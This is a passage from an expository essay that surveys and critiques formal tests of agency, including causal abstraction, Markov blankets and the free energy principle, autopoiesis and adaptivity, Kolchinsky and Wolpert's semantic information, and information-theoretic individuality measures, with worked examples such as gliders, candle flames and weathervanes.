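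*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective, and therefore not an objective feature of a system. Speed is a counterexample to this inference too.

The paper's own test, which counts a system as an agent only if its rule for transforming information adapts, also seems to depend on a frame. Suppose a program learns by adjusting its weights. If we treat the weights as part of the rule, the rule adapts and the program may be an agent. If we treat them as part of the memory, the rule for using and updating them never changes, so the program fails the test. This is much the same choice as whether to label the cheese's position a mechanism.

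*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that requiring an outside agent to define the boundary between a system and its surroundings leads to an infinite regress, presumably because that agent would need another agent to define its own boundary. The objection applies to the view that observers create agents by drawing boundaries around them. It doesn't apply to the view that observers only choose which systems to ask about, because on that view whether a system is an agent doesn't depend on an observer.

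### What could choose the frame?

Kenton and colleagues recommend choosing variables that observers know exactly how to measure and change. Each variable's possible values should cover every outcome without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another by definition. These criteria exclude badly constructed graphs, but none of the thermometer graphs.

Predictive power helps us choose a description only after we decide what to predict. The coarse actor-critic graph is simpler and correctly predicts what happens when someone swaps the levers and lets the system learn, but it gives the wrong prediction if someone also freezes the critic. So the best description depends partly on which interventions are possible or of interest.

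The theory of *causal abstraction* makes this precise. It defines when a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the condition

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the detailed model, H is the coarse one and i is an intervention. The function τ translates detailed states into coarse ones, and ω does the same for interventions. Intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the coarse model.

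This condition can rule out bad coarse-grainings. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes how to turn it into a measure of how far a coarse model falls short. But the result depends on which interventions are permitted. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) includes a coarse model that fails the strictest version of the test but is a valid and useful abstraction if certain interventions are excluded.

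Several models can also pass at once. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that receives four bits and checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. Another description of the same circuit keeps the answer for the first pair, drops the answer for the second, and calculates the final result directly from all four bits. Each description can be translated perfectly into the other. They differ in which changes to the circuit count as basic operations, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

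If any translation is allowed, the condition rules out almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, given reasonable assumptions, any neural network implements any algorithm under some translation. In one experiment, they compared language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. They found translations under which the models' responses to interventions matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time. An AI that could use any translation might find agents almost anywhere.

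Requiring the translation to be linear avoids this result, but a network may not store all its information linearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to trade off a translation's complexity against its accuracy. But they also found that simpler translations were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so the complexity of the translation does carry information about what a network has learned. Orseau and colleagues' test relies on a similar idea, since an invented goal needs as long a description as the behaviour it explains.

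Another approach is to look for variables that carry over from one description to another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observers who make the same predictions about what they can see but explain it with different hidden variables. They prove that a hidden variable in one observer's model can always be recovered from the other's model if it meets two conditions. First, once the variable is known, the separate parts of the observations give no further information about one another. Second, the variable can be worked out from each part alone. For example, the temperature of a gas can be worked out from any large region of it, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region gives no further information about the state of another. The proof also assumes that the other observer's hidden variables meet the first condition and that both observers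 divide their observations into the same parts.

Such variables don't always exist, and it isn't clear that people's goals are among them. Any one week of a woman's life might show that she is training for a marathon. But knowing her goal doesn't make the weeks independent of each other, because they also have her job and her sore knee in common. Temperature meets both conditions and isn't an agent, so the conditions could help an AI choose variables for a test of agency but couldn't replace the test.

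## Is a boundary with the surroundings enough to make an agent?

Most of the tests so far need someone to decide beforehand where a system ends and its surroundings begin. The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts with the boundary instead and tries to derive agent-like behaviour from it. According to his *free energy principle*, anything that lasts long enough and has the right kind of boundary, called a Markov blanket, will look as if it has beliefs about its surroundings and acts on them.

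### How a Markov blanket works

Suppose the water outside a cell is equally likely to be hot or cold. A receptor on the cell's surface matches the water nine times in ten, and a chemical inside the cell matches the receptor nine times in ten. The chemical then matches the water with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it carries 0.32 bits of information about the water. But if an observer knows that the receptor is in its "hot" state, the chemical is in its "hot" state with probability 0.9, whether the water is hot or cold. Learning the water's temperature would tell the observer nothing more about the chemical, so the receptor is a Markov blanket between the chemical and the water.

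The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the term "Markov blanket", gave a method for finding a variable's blanket in a causal diagram without loops. The blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to the knee-jerk reflex. Either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make neurons in the spine fire and the leg kick. The hammer and the command are normally unrelated. But if the neurons fired and the hammer didn't strike, the brain probably sent a command. Knowing the effect makes each cause informative about the other, so the blanket of the brain's command has to include the hammer.

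In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) divides the blanket into two parts. *Sensory states* affect the inside but aren't directly affected by it, while *active states* affect the outside but aren't directly affected by it. In a cell, the surface of the membrane might provide the sensory states, and the filaments beneath it might provide the active states. Influence can then run in a circle, from the outside through the sensory states to the inside, and back out through the active states.

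### From a boundary to beliefs

Friston's argument has five steps:

1. The system lasts. Random disturbances keep knocking it about, but in the long run it spends a stable share of its time in each of its possible states.
2. To last, it must tend to return to the states it usually occupies, or the disturbances would scatter it. Friston compares its route to a winding mountain path, because it may circle round as it climbs towards more probable states.
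3. The blanket prevents the inside and the active states from responding directly to the outside. They still move towards states that are probable given what usually happens outside.
4. The inside therefore carries information about the outside, and an observer can interpret each internal state as a belief about it.
5. On this interpretation, the inside changes as if it were improving its beliefs, and the active states change as if they were keeping the system in its usual condition.

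*Free energy* combines the last two steps in one quantity. If b is the state of the blanket and q is the belief that the internal state stands for, then

F = −log p(b) + D(q ‖ p(outside | b))

The first term, called *surprise*, is large when the blanket is in an unusual state. The second measures how far q is from the belief that Bayes' rule would give, and it is never negative. In the cell example, the receptor is in its "hot" state half the time, so the surprise of that state is log 2, or 0.69 nats. When the receptor is in that state, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the water is hot. If the chemical stands for that belief, the second term is zero and F is 0.69. If it stands for even odds, the second term is 0.51 and F is 1.20.

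A system can reduce its free energy by improving its beliefs or by acting so that its sensory states are less surprising. Friston calls this combination *active inference*. The claim is only that systems appear to do this, much as Dennett's chess computer can be treated as if it wanted to win.

### The primordial soup

To illustrate the argument, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems, each with a position and an electrochemical state. Subsystems affected one another only at short range, and a randomly chosen third of them couldn't affect the others' electrochemistry. After about 2,000 simulated seconds, the soup had settled into a jostling cluster. Friston took the eight most interconnected subsystems as the inside and used Pearl's recipe to find their blanket, which surrounded them rather like a cell membrane.

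Friston then checked whether activity inside the blanket could predict movement outside it. For five of the 82 external subsystems, the prediction was better than any he got after reversing the external movements in time, which destroys any real connection. In another experiment, he stopped the internal, sensory or active subsystems from affecting their neighbours' electrochemistry, and each time the structure fell apart.

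These results fit the theory, but much simpler explanations would also fit them. Friston notes that two pendulum clocks on the same beam can synchronize, so that the motion of one predicts the motion of the other. A crystal would also fall apart if someone switched off the forces between its atoms. The boundary in the simulation also depended on Friston's choices. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that he decided in advance how many subsystems would count as internal, and ignored the physical pushes between them when drawing the diagram.

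### Stones, flames and pendulums

Friston argues that blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances, and that the universe probably contains uncountably many. This leads to the objection that the principle makes everything an agent. *The Problem of Meaning* mentions arguments that swinging pendulums, pebbles and Watt governors (the spinning weights that regulate a steam engine) all minimise free energy.

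Friston raised the problem in the 2013 paper and suggested that living things might have the blankets with the lowest entropy, meaning those that vary least. But a petrified stone, which doesn't act on its surroundings, also has low entropy, as Friston concedes. Friston therefore added that living systems move among their possible states while returning to a limited number of them, but a pendulum clock seems to do this too.

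According to Friston, a candle flame fails even the basic test because gas streaming from its surface almost instantly destroys any pattern of interactions between molecules. It is strange that the stone passes and the flame fails, since only the flame does anything to keep itself going, by melting and burning more wax.

### Too wide and too narrow

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that very few systems meet the principle's conditions. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found two definitions of a blanket in Friston's work. One requires that the inside and the outside never affect each other directly, and the other that they be statistically independent given the blanket's current state. Neither definition implies the other. In one of the paper's counterexamples, four variables satisfy the first definition, but the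 inside and the outside still have a correlation of 0.15 given the blanket's state.

The leftover correlation comes from the past. Suppose a letter came through the front door and is now on the kitchen table instead of in the postman's bag. The door's current state doesn't show that the letter passed through, so the table and the bag remain correlated even if an observer knows that state exactly. Systems that remember their past seem especially likely to fail this definition, which is a difficulty for a theory of minds because minds have memories.

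Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined some of the simplest systems the theory could apply to, whose variables affect one another weakly and linearly. Even in these systems, the loop of perception and action usually made the inside and the outside dependent on each other again. To link a system's behaviour to free energy, the argument also needs a condition that holds only if the parts affect each other equally in both directions. This is rarely true of living things; light, for example, changes the state of an eye far more than the eye changes the light.

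Biehl and colleagues show that, under this further condition, the sensory states can no longer affect the inside directly, and the active states can no longer affect the outside directly. The outside, sensory states, active states and inside then form a chain, in that order, in which each interacts directly only with its neighbours. This fairly describes the layers of a stone, whose atoms also push on one another equally. The strict version of the criterion may therefore fit stones better than mice, which would make it both too broad and too narrow.

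A blanket doesn't guarantee that a system has accurate beliefs about its surroundings. Friston's 2013 proof requires a belief that depends only on the internal state, but Biehl and colleagues construct systems that meet both definitions of a blanket and have no suitable belief. Where one does exist, it can be wrong by any amount. Friston argues that the belief's error must be as small as possible, and therefore zero, because it doesn't vary with the internal and active states. This doesn't follow, since an error can be constant without being minimal, as with a clock that is always three hours slow.

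Later versions of the principle attach the belief to the most likely internal state for each state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different theory, which their main critique doesn't cover. But they observe that the blanket alone now determines the belief, so it isn't clear in what sense the belief belongs to the internal state.

In some later versions, the claim is also only that systems minimise free energy on average. Aguilera and colleagues reply that the average may look nothing like what a system does. On a two-way road, for instance, the average velocity of the cars can be zero although every car is moving. Similarly, in the weakly connected systems that met the further condition, the average flow implied, to a first approximation, that the most likely state of the outside would stay the same, when in fact it kept changing.

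In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts that these derivations are largely correct but denies that they invalidate the principle. Sakthivadivel conjectures that the principle would regain its explanatory power if it described a system's whole path through time instead of its momentary states. According to *As One and Many*, the path version also doesn't require the system to have reached a steady state.

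Using whole paths solves the problem of the letter, since an observer who knows everything that has ever come through the door knows about the letter. More generally, suppose the outside directly affects only the sensory states, the inside directly affects only the active states, and each part has its own random disturbances. If the inside and the outside began independent, they remain independent given the full history of the blanket. But fixing the criterion's narrowness in this way makes it too wide again, because stones easily meet it. If atoms affect only their nearest neighbours, a stone's outermost layer can serve as its sensory states and the next layer as its active states.

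### A test on chemical spots

Few researchers have checked whether lifelike things have Markov blankets. Pearson (2026) did so in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, using a simulated mixture of two chemicals in which spots grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die.

Pearson compared the concentration in the core of each spot with the concentration in a ring just outside it, using about 96,000 observations. The two concentrations shared 0.075 nats of information. If the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge were a Markov blanket, knowing that flow would reduce the shared information to zero, but it raised it to 0.130 nats.

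The flow depends on the difference between the two sides. An observer who knows that the inside is at 10, 3 units higher than the outside, can work out that the outside is at 7. The inside and the outside, like the hammer and the brain's command, are therefore two causes that become informative about each other once the observer knows their joint effect. Pearson also tried the concentrations at the edge itself, but knowing them reduced the shared information only to 0.061 nats.

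A thick boundary worked much better. Pearson used a band of the surrounding mixture as the boundary and measured how much information the inside of a spot shared with the region beyond the band, given the flow and the concentrations in the band. The spots had a radius of about 21 pixels, and for comparison Pearson repeated the calculation for discs of the same size where there was no spot.

| Shared information (nats) | No band | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
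|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty discs | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The true values can't be negative, so the figures below zero are estimation noise. A band about as wide as a spot's radius acts as a blanket, but an even thinner one is enough for an empty disc. The separation comes from the way chemicals spread through the mixture, and any patch of it has the same property. An AI that looked for blankets in this mixture would find them around empty patches as well as spots.

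Pearson's test is limited because it used rough summaries of the inside and the outside at a single moment, and its simulated chemistry lacked the random disturbances that Friston's theory assumes. Some other set of variables might separate the spots from their surroundings without also separating the empty discs from theirs, but nobody has found one.

### A boundary in the diagram or in the world?

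Bruineberg and colleagues think the literature confuses what they call *Pearl blankets* with what they call *Friston blankets*. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a diagram that helps a scientist work out which variables can be ignored. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a physical boundary between an organism and the world. They argue that the success of Pearl blankets in statistics is not evidence for Friston blankets, which need their own assumptions.

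In the knee-jerk diagram, the blanket of the brain's command includes the hammer, which nobody would call part of the patient's boundary. If the scientist treats the spinal neurons as the inside instead, the hammer becomes a sensory state, and the neurons are supposedly inferring the doctor's intentions. Adding the tendon between the hammer and the neurons to the diagram would produce yet another blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that scientists can't simply detect blankets in nature and use them to find where a system ends.

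Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that distinguishing the two kinds of blanket is helpful but think there is a continuum between them. They have a point, because a boundary, like a speed, can be relative to a frame and still be real. But merely having a blanket still doesn't distinguish agents from anything else, because Pearl's recipe gives one for every variable in every diagram.

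### Adding something to the blanket

Defenders of the principle have largely accepted that a blanket isn't enough. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021), a reply by Friston, Da Costa and Parr to Biehl and colleagues, uses the blanket to define a "thing" and holds that any thing in a suitable steady state can be interpreted as performing an elementary kind of inference. On this view, the blanket distinguishes things from their surroundings, and any distinction between agents and other things needs a further criterion.

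*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes *mere* active inference from *adaptive* active inference. Its example of the first is two pendulums that hang from a movable beam. The beam is a Markov blanket between them, because each pendulum affects the other only by moving it, and if someone holds the beam still, the pendulums can't synchronise. This boundary is enough for each pendulum to engage in mere active inference. Adaptive active inference also requires that a system can change how it interacts with its surroundings, guided by a model of what its possible actions would lead to. A pendulum can't do this, but a mouse can, for example when it looks for a way round an obstacle.

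This does separate mice from pendulums, but only because of the model of future actions. The test also needs a way to tell whether a system has such a model. The free energy principle can't settle this, because it lets an observer attribute a model to the pendulum too. Biehl and Virgo's check on a machine's internal states has a similar difficulty, because one machine can have several incompatible interpretations.

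In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023), Friston and colleagues sort systems with blankets into several classes. Some have no active states, so they can't act. In the class they call "strange", the active states affect the inside only through the senses. An observer can then interpret the inside as inferring both the system's own actions and the state of the outside. Friston and colleagues suggest that strange systems may be the ones whose behaviour deserves to be called sentient.

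This condition is more precise than Kirchhoff and colleagues' and excludes many inert objects. But it concerns only how a system's parts affect one another. A toy car that steers towards a lamp seems to meet it, as long as the motor sends no signal to the control chip and the chip registers the car's movements only through a light sensor. The systems that meet the condition would then include some very simple machines as well as people and mice.

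Recent work gives the Markov blanket a smaller role. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats blankets as ways to redescribe organisation that already exists, and explicitly denies that having one makes a system alive or an agent. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), processes such as self-maintenance create an organism's boundary, and the blanket describes that boundary mathematically. Both accounts leave self-maintenance, or something close to it, to explain what makes a system an agent.

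### Finding boundaries automatically

A blanket could still be useful for finding objects to examine with other tests. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that uses the motion of a system's small parts to label each one as inside an object, on its boundary or in the surroundings, without being given the objects' locations beforehand. The labels can change over time, so the algorithm can follow an object that moves or exchanges matter with its surroundings, as a living body does.

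The method partly answers Bruineberg and colleagues' complaint that someone has to choose the inside first, though the results still depend on what the algorithm observes and what kinds of object its model allows. It isn't a test of agency, since Beck and Ramstead report that it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse and a Newton's cradle (a desk toy with a row of hanging steel balls) as well as those of a simulated cell. An AI could use it to suggest candidates for the tests of Orseau and colleagues or Kenton and colleagues, which require the system to be specified first. The AI would then have to run those tests on every candidate, including steel balls as well as people.

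## Must an agent keep itself in existence?

One tradition in biology and philosophy holds that an agent must maintain its own existence, because only something that can cease to exist has anything at stake in what it does. A living cell has to keep rebuilding its membrane to stay alive, while a stone does nothing to maintain its boundary.

### From self-production to adaptivity

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela thought that all living things share a form of organisation, which they called *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own parts and boundary, which keep the network running. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough to react.

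Autopoiesis by itself gives only a yes-or-no standard, because a system either survives or falls apart. But bacteria swim towards sugar because more of it is better for them than less, as Thompson (2011) points out. To explain these differences of degree, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added *adaptivity*, a system's ability to regulate itself in relation to the limits of what it can survive. For example, a bacterium is adaptive if it swims away from a poison while it is still healthy.

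### Three conditions

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned these ideas into three conditions. An agent must define its own individuality, so that it doesn't need an observer to mark it off from its surroundings. It must be the active source of what it does. And it must regulate what it does according to its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail by them. The paper applies the conditions to five cases.

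| Case | Own individuality | Active source | Own norms | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts apply to particular interactions. The person with the tremor is an agent when reaching for a cup.

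Being an active source is the hardest condition to define. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether the system changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. Someone diving off a cliff does this by jumping, which replaces solid ground with free fall. They don't rely on energy supply alone, because a gliding bird lets the wind supply most of the energy. Measuring what influences what also does little to distinguish the diver from someone who falls, since the two move in almost the same way.

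The formal definition has two main parts:

1. The system is a network of processes. Each one depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the network.
2. The system changes the conditions of its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help to keep some of those processes going.

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to benefit or suffer from its actions in a way that affects its continued activity, and they exclude systems that only follow norms imposed from outside. A simple model cell can meet both requirements. Its reactions and its membrane depend on each other, and it pumps ions out through the membrane to keep its internal concentrations within limits it can survive. A thermostat fails because its parts don't need one another to last, a person chose the target temperature, and a cold room does it no harm. A program that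 learned to find cheese fails for similar reasons, since its programmers decided what to reward and it runs just as well if it never finds any.

### A glider in the Game of Life

The definition is difficult to check on a living cell, which has too many processes to list. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Randall Beer used a much simpler candidate, the glider, developing an idea from *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At each step, an "on" square stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an "off" square turns on only if exactly three are. A *glider* is a pattern of five "on" squares that reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Beer also counts the surrounding "off" squares as part of the glider, because the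 pattern can't reproduce itself unless they are off.

The 24 cells immediately around the glider can be on or off in about 16.8 million combinations. Beer tested all of them on each of the glider's two basic shapes. One shape survived the next step in 72,440 cases and the other in 22,496, so more than 99.5% of the combinations destroyed each shape. Beer then let the surroundings develop by the rules of the game in an otherwise empty grid. The sturdier shape lasted more than ten steps in only 2,241 of the 72,440 arrangements it had survived for one step.

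Beer uses these results to question whether adaptivity needs to be added to autopoiesis. The surroundings that a glider survives fall into six classes, according to how they change it, and each change affects what it can survive next. Beer argues that the glider therefore already responds to its situation as better or worse in some respects. But worn brakes also make a car more vulnerable to the next hill, and that doesn't show that the car responds to its situation as better or worse. A bacterium that flees a poison changes course in a way that usually helps it. The glider alternates between a sturdier and a more fragile shape in empty space, but nothing in Beer's results suggests that it tends towards the sturdier one when danger is near.

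Researchers who model survival usually set the limits themselves, for instance by deciding that a cell dies if some chemical falls below a certain concentration. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) derived the limits from the glider's own organisation. They mapped this organisation as 352 processes with 5,912 dependencies between them, and used the map to work out which surroundings would destroy the glider.

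Two findings by Beer and colleagues complicate the idea of adaptivity. The glider's survival depends partly on cells two rows away, which it can't detect, so a system may have precise limits without being able to respond to them. The limits also depend on one decision by the observer. Beer and colleagues count a glider as destroyed if its organisation breaks down at all, but they could have counted it as surviving if it re-formed immediately.

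### Scrambling information

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a way to measure how much any physical system's survival depends on the information it has about its surroundings. They scramble that information and see how the system's survival changes.

A bird that has hidden food for the winter remembers where the food is. If an experimenter moved such birds to randomly chosen forests, their memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more of them would die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields would barely change how fast they crumble. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy, but moving it to another patch of warm ocean would barely affect whether it lasts the next hour. The bird's information therefore has a high value, while any information in the rock or the hurricane has very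 little.

The calculation needs a *viability function*, a number for how far the system still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use the negative of the system's entropy, because a living body can take only a tiny share of the arrangements open to its atoms. The value of the information is then

ΔV = S(scrambled) − S(actual)

where S is the system's entropy at the end of a chosen period.

Their worked example has five locations in a row, with food equally likely to be in any of them. The system starts in the middle with a correct record of where the food is, which is 2.32 bits of information (log₂ 5). It moves towards the recorded location and eats if it comes within one place of the food. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy "dead" state that it almost never leaves.

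Suppose the experimenter replaces the record with a random location. If the food is in one of the three middle places, the system eats at once whatever the record contains. If the food is at one end, the system misses it whenever the random location is the central one or on the wrong side, which happens three times in five. It therefore starves with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 0.24. Kolchinsky and Wolpert put the resulting loss of viability after five steps at 22.1 bits.

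The record only has to distinguish "left end", "middle" and "right end", because confusing the three middle locations does no harm. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.37 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this the *semantic information*, the smallest amount that leaves viability unchanged. The other 0.95 of the original 2.32 bits have no effect on the system's viability.

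They suggest that a system is an agent to the extent that it has a large measure of semantic information, but leave open which measure to use. The choice matters for a system that carries the same record but moves away from the food. Its information has negative value, because the system would live longer without it. Yet the amount of semantic information is still positive, because that measure counts every bit that affects survival, whether it helps or harms. MEG has the same ambiguity, since a mouse that always runs away from cheese gets the maximum score.

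Kolchinsky and Wolpert also suggest trying different boundaries and timescales and keeping those with the most semantic information. This would be a way to search for agents, but they haven't yet tried it. The scientist has to choose the viability function too, and low entropy is a crude choice. A human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros would lose little viability by this measure.

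### Can a system set its own goals?

The condition that an agent must have its own norms has proved hard to express mathematically. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, by Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, attempts to do so without requiring the system to produce or maintain itself. In their model, a lower level contains physical quantities, such as the connection strengths of two neural networks that compute functions X and Y. An upper level specifies an equation for the functions to satisfy, such as XY = YX, and feedback adjusts the connection strengths until the equation holds. A separate rule at the upper level can replace the equation with another, which starts new activity at the lower level. Ohmura and colleagues identify this rule with the "I" that initiates actions, and argue that the model meets all three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues.

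The model shows how a system could switch goals without an outside trigger. But a programmer could have written the switching rule, and the system would have nothing to lose by failing. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet clear how a system could determine meaningful goals internally, as the norms condition requires.

Some biologists doubt that a list of conditions can settle such questions. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that people use fixed criteria to divide the world into agents and non-agents, although agency isn't all-or-nothing. The theoretical biologist James DiFrisco goes further, arguing with Richard Gawne in 2025 that "agency" either renames something biologists already study, such as flexible behaviour, or suggests a mysterious force that explains nothing. The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that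 they have misunderstood the proposal, which she says involves no conscious desires and makes testable claims about how organisms regulate themselves.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure gives Sultan's side some support because it predicts what will happen if someone scrambles a system's information. It also fits Mitchell's view, since it comes in degrees. It doesn't resolve DiFrisco's narrower complaint that nobody can test whether an organism devises its own goals unless the organism can report on its mental states.

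### A flame, a robot, an ant and a hunger striker

A candle flame seems to meet the first part of the formal definition, because its heat melts the wax that fuels the burning, which produces more heat. Hot air rising from the flame also draws in fresh oxygen, which may seem to meet the second part. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that regulation means compensating for a threat, whereas a flame short of oxygen burns less strongly and so draws in less air rather than more. The scrambling test also excludes the flame, because it would burn about as well on any similar candle.

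Some robots return to their charger whenever their battery runs low. Such a robot's current, computations and movements all depend on one another, and they stop if it fails to recharge. Barandiaran and colleagues don't require agents to be alive, so they can't exclude the robot on that ground. They could object that its designer chose when it should recharge, and that it doesn't build or repair itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's verdict depends on the viability function. A robot with a flat battery keeps its shape for years, so if viability means low entropy, losing track of the charger barely lowers it. If viability means the probability that the robot is still running, which their framework also allows, losing track of the charger lowers it a lot.

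A sterile worker ant easily passes this test because it feeds itself and avoids danger, though it would be a problem for a theory that made reproduction the goal of every agent. It is harder to explain how an ant that dies defending the nest is acting for a goal of its own. A defender of the test could say that the colony is the self-maintaining system in that case and the ant is one of its parts.

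That answer doesn't work for a woman on hunger strike, who may be acting alone and has chosen her cause. Her information about the injustice she is protesting has negative value on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, since she would probably eat without it. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that habits, personalities and ways of life maintain themselves, as bodies do, and can have norms that conflict with survival. Refusing food maintains her commitment even as it weakens her body, and the definition requires only that an action help to maintain *some* of the processes that make up the system. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency in this way from the first protocells to human autonomy.

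This reply makes the criterion much less strict. If a commitment can count as a self-maintaining process, a pattern of behaviour that reinforces itself in a machine might count too. Barandiaran and colleagues welcome this possibility as an opportunity for robotics. Nathaniel Barrett raises a different objection, that the norms this tradition explicitly defines are purely negative. They can explain why a system avoids whatever would destroy it, but not why a woman who could keep her body and character intact in many ways would choose one of those ways over another.

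The criterion handles a completely paralysed person better than Kenton and colleagues' test does, because the person's body still regulates its temperature by changing how much blood flows to the skin. But an AI that identified the person as an agent this way would learn only what keeps the body alive, not what the person wants.

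## Can information and control be used to measure agency?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert count only the information that affects a system's survival. Simpler measures count all the information that passes between a system's past, its surroundings and its future, whether or not it benefits the system. A computer can calculate these simpler measures for any small simulated system, and one researcher has compared several of them on the same set of simulated brains.

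### How far does a system determine its own future?

Suppose an observer divides the world into a system, whose current state is S, and an environment, whose current state is E. Together, S and E carry information about the system's next state, S′. It is hard to say how much of this information comes from the system itself, because S and E often carry some of the same information.

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008) credit the overlap to the environment. Their measure of *autonomy* is

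A = I(S′; S | E)

This is how much an observer who already knows the state of the environment learns about the system's next state from its current one. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, call the same quantity *colonial individuality* and add two more:

A* = I(S′; S)

nC = I(S′; E | S)

*Organismal individuality*, A*, measures how well a system predicts its own future, including any predictive information it shares with its environment. *Environmental determination*, nC, measures how much the environment adds to that prediction once the observer knows the system's state.

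The measures disagree even for very simple systems. The table gives the scores, in bits, for four systems that each have two equally common states. Half of the coins are heads up, and nobody touches them. The weathervane points north or south and takes one step to follow the wind. The lamp has a button that toggles it on and off, and someone presses the button at random half the time.

| System | Organismal (A*) | Colonial (A) | Environmental (nC) |
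|---|---|---|---|
| Coins on a table | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weathervane, wind direction random at each step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weathervane, wind stays the same nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Lamp with a button | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the steady wind, a vane that points north will probably still point north at the next step, but only because the wind rarely changes. For an observer who knows the wind, the vane's current direction adds nothing to the prediction, so its autonomy is zero. Neither the lamp's current state nor the button alone predicts whether the lamp will be on at the next step, but together they determine it.

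Krakauer and colleagues associate high organismal scores with complex organisms, which have absorbed a lot of information about their surroundings through evolution or learning. They associate high colonial scores with microbes, which share less information with their surroundings and regulate themselves through constant interaction with those surroundings. Environmental determination is supposed to pick out patterns that the surroundings impose, such as vortices in an unevenly heated fluid. But the coins get the highest possible organismal and colonial scores simply by staying as they are, so high scores aren't evidence of goals, even if they may be typical of organisms.

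The measures also don't determine where a system ends. Krakauer and colleagues imagine visitors to another planet who want to find its living things without knowing what to look for, much like an AI searching its world model for people. They suggest moving variables from the environment into the system and checking whether its individuality rises. But they admit neither A nor A* ever falls as the system grows. Counting a mouse and one of the untouched coins as a single system raises both scores by one bit. They say finding a precise boundary would require a penalty for size, but they don't specify one.

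*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025) applies the idea to groups of species in simulated ecosystems. A group counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse. Raw scores never fall when something is added, so no group could meet the second condition without an adjustment for size, and the result depends on how the observer makes that adjustment.

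In *First-principles definitions of agents*, Baltieri (2023) lists the lack of a rule for drawing the boundary and the lack of any account of action as limitations. The state S includes everything about the system and does not separate what the system does from what happens to it.

### What could the system do?

Empowerment does separate them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), define it as the most information that a system's actions can carry to its own later observations:

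Empowerment = max I(actions; later observation)

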